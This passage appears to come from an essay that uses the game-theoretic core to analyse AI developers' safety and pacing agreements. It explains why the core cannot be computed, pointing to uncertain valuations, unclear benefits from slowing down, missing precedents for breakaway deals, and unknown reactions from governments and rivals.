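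Amodei also says that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and finds that those companies then become more interested in that practice. If he is right, companies get back part of what they give up for some safety measures. That makes these measures weaker evidence of a willingness to make sacrifices, but easier to sustain, because a company that dropped them would lose recruits as well as its rivals' trust. This works better for visible practices such as audits than for slowing down, which could make a company lose its lead.

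Both views could be right about different parts of the agreements. Developers seem to share an interest in avoiding incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and most of what they have signed concerns such incidents. They haven't yet had to show how much revenue or how large a lead they would give up.

### Why nobody can compute the core

Finding the core for the six companies in the White House accord would require checking 62 groups and knowing what each could secure by leaving, under each assumption about how the other companies would respond. Nobody outside the companies knows this, and the companies themselves probably don't either.

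It isn't known what a company would lose by slowing down. Company valuations don't measure this loss, because they reflect everything investors expect a company to earn, not the difference between its earnings with and without an agreement. Valuations also change quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in late May 2026, and by late September, according to Basu, its leaked prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion.

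In several of the models, by contrast, a shortfall of about 1% determined whether a stable division existed, so an estimate that can double in four months is too variable to show whether one exists.

The benefit of slowing down is even harder to estimate. Amodei's worst case for the coming year, a takeover of the internet, could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Calculating each company's payoff from that figure requires the probability of the takeover, how much pacing would reduce that probability, and how much of the loss the company would bear. Developers disagree about such probabilities, and harm to everyone else counts toward a company's payoff only if the company cares about it.

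We also don't know how much a breakaway group could gain. In the research race, a pair breaks away only if pooling saves a lot of money. Companies have rented computing power to one another, but no two leading developers have merged their research, so there is no precedent from which to estimate the saving.

Even the quick check gives no clear answer on whether any smaller group would benefit from its own deal if there were no wider agreement. Companies' existing deals show that pairs can gain from working together, but those gains are already part of the disagreement point, so only further deals would count.

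The last unknown is how everyone else would respond. If two American companies left a pacing agreement, the others might race, keep a smaller agreement, or ask the government to stop the two that left. The government has shown that it can delay a model for weeks, but not that it would do so to protect a private agreement. Chinese developers might hardly change their plans, or they might use the break-up as a reason to speed up. Each response gives a different core, and no AI developer has yet left a joint slowdown, so there is no example to learn from.
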